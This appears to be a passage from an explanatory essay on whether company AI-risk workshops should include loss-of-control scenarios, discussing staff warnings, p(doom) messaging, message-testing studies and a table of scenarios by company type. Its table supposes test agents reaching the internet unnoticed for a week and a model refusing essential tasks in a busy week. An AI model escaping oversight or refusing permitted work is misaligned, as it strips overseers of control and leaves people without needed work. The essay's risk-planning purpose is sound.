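Saxe and Ceylan both work in security, but they reacted very differently to the Hugging Face attack. Saxe saw a turning point in AI safety, while Ceylan warned people to look past the publicity. These views are compatible, but a workshop of people who shared Ceylan's view would probably start by asking why the company wanted to discuss loss-of-control scenarios.

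At frontier developers, some of the strongest warnings come from staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly supported him. But people who resign or post about extinction are unlikely to be typical even of their own companies, and their views are weak evidence of how a product manager at a bank would respond.

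Axios notes that researchers can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people take it as a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. A facilitator who puts such a number on a slide should explain who produced it and how.

An arts and humanities specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence, but warned that being easy to talk about doesn't make something the greatest risk.

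Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations, reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. The test concerned civic action, so it is only indirect evidence about employees. Still, "we couldn't stop this agent before Monday" seems a better way to open a workshop than "AI could end humanity".

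A company could test this on its own staff with a design like that of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. The survey randomly assigned participants to read either one of several warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, to compare their reactions. A company could send half of its workshop participants a briefing about existential risk and the other half one about an agent that staff can't stop in time, then count the workable controls each half proposes. With only a dozen participants, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the company would need to repeat the test over several workshops.

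### A developer and a retailer

Frontier developers have the strongest reason to include loss-of-control scenarios, because they could cause such an event and might be able to prevent it, and others can do little of that work for them. The objections are good reasons to choose specific scenarios, protect the time spent on present harms and keep the work separate from lobbying, but not to leave out loss of control.

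A retailer that buys access to a model can do almost nothing about human extinction. *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* argues that organisations using AI are central to preventing harm to society, partly because they are adopting it so quickly and the public understands so little about it. The retailer therefore has good reason to spend most of its workshop on harms its own systems could cause.

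A company should also plan for a purchased system that fails or becomes unavailable. Hugging Face had this problem during the July attack. According to Platformer, the company couldn't defend itself with OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models because the US government had required limits, intended to stop attackers, on their cybersecurity abilities, so it used Chinese models instead.

The table suggests one scenario for each type of company.

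| Type of company | What it can change | A scenario worth an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training, testing, access and release | Agents in a test reach the internet, and nobody notices for a week |
| Maker of AI products | The product's tools, limits and choice of model | The supplier updates its model, and the product starts taking actions it used to leave to people |
| Deployer | Permissions, human approval and manual alternatives | The model stops working, or refuses essential tasks, in the busiest week of the year |

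If the retailer spent an hour on the last scenario, it might find that nobody has placed an order by hand since it started using the purchasing agent, or that its suppliers' phone numbers are stored in the system that fails in the scenario. It can fix both problems in a week, and the fixes would help whether the model had a software fault, the model's supplier had withdrawn it, or its developer had lost control of it.
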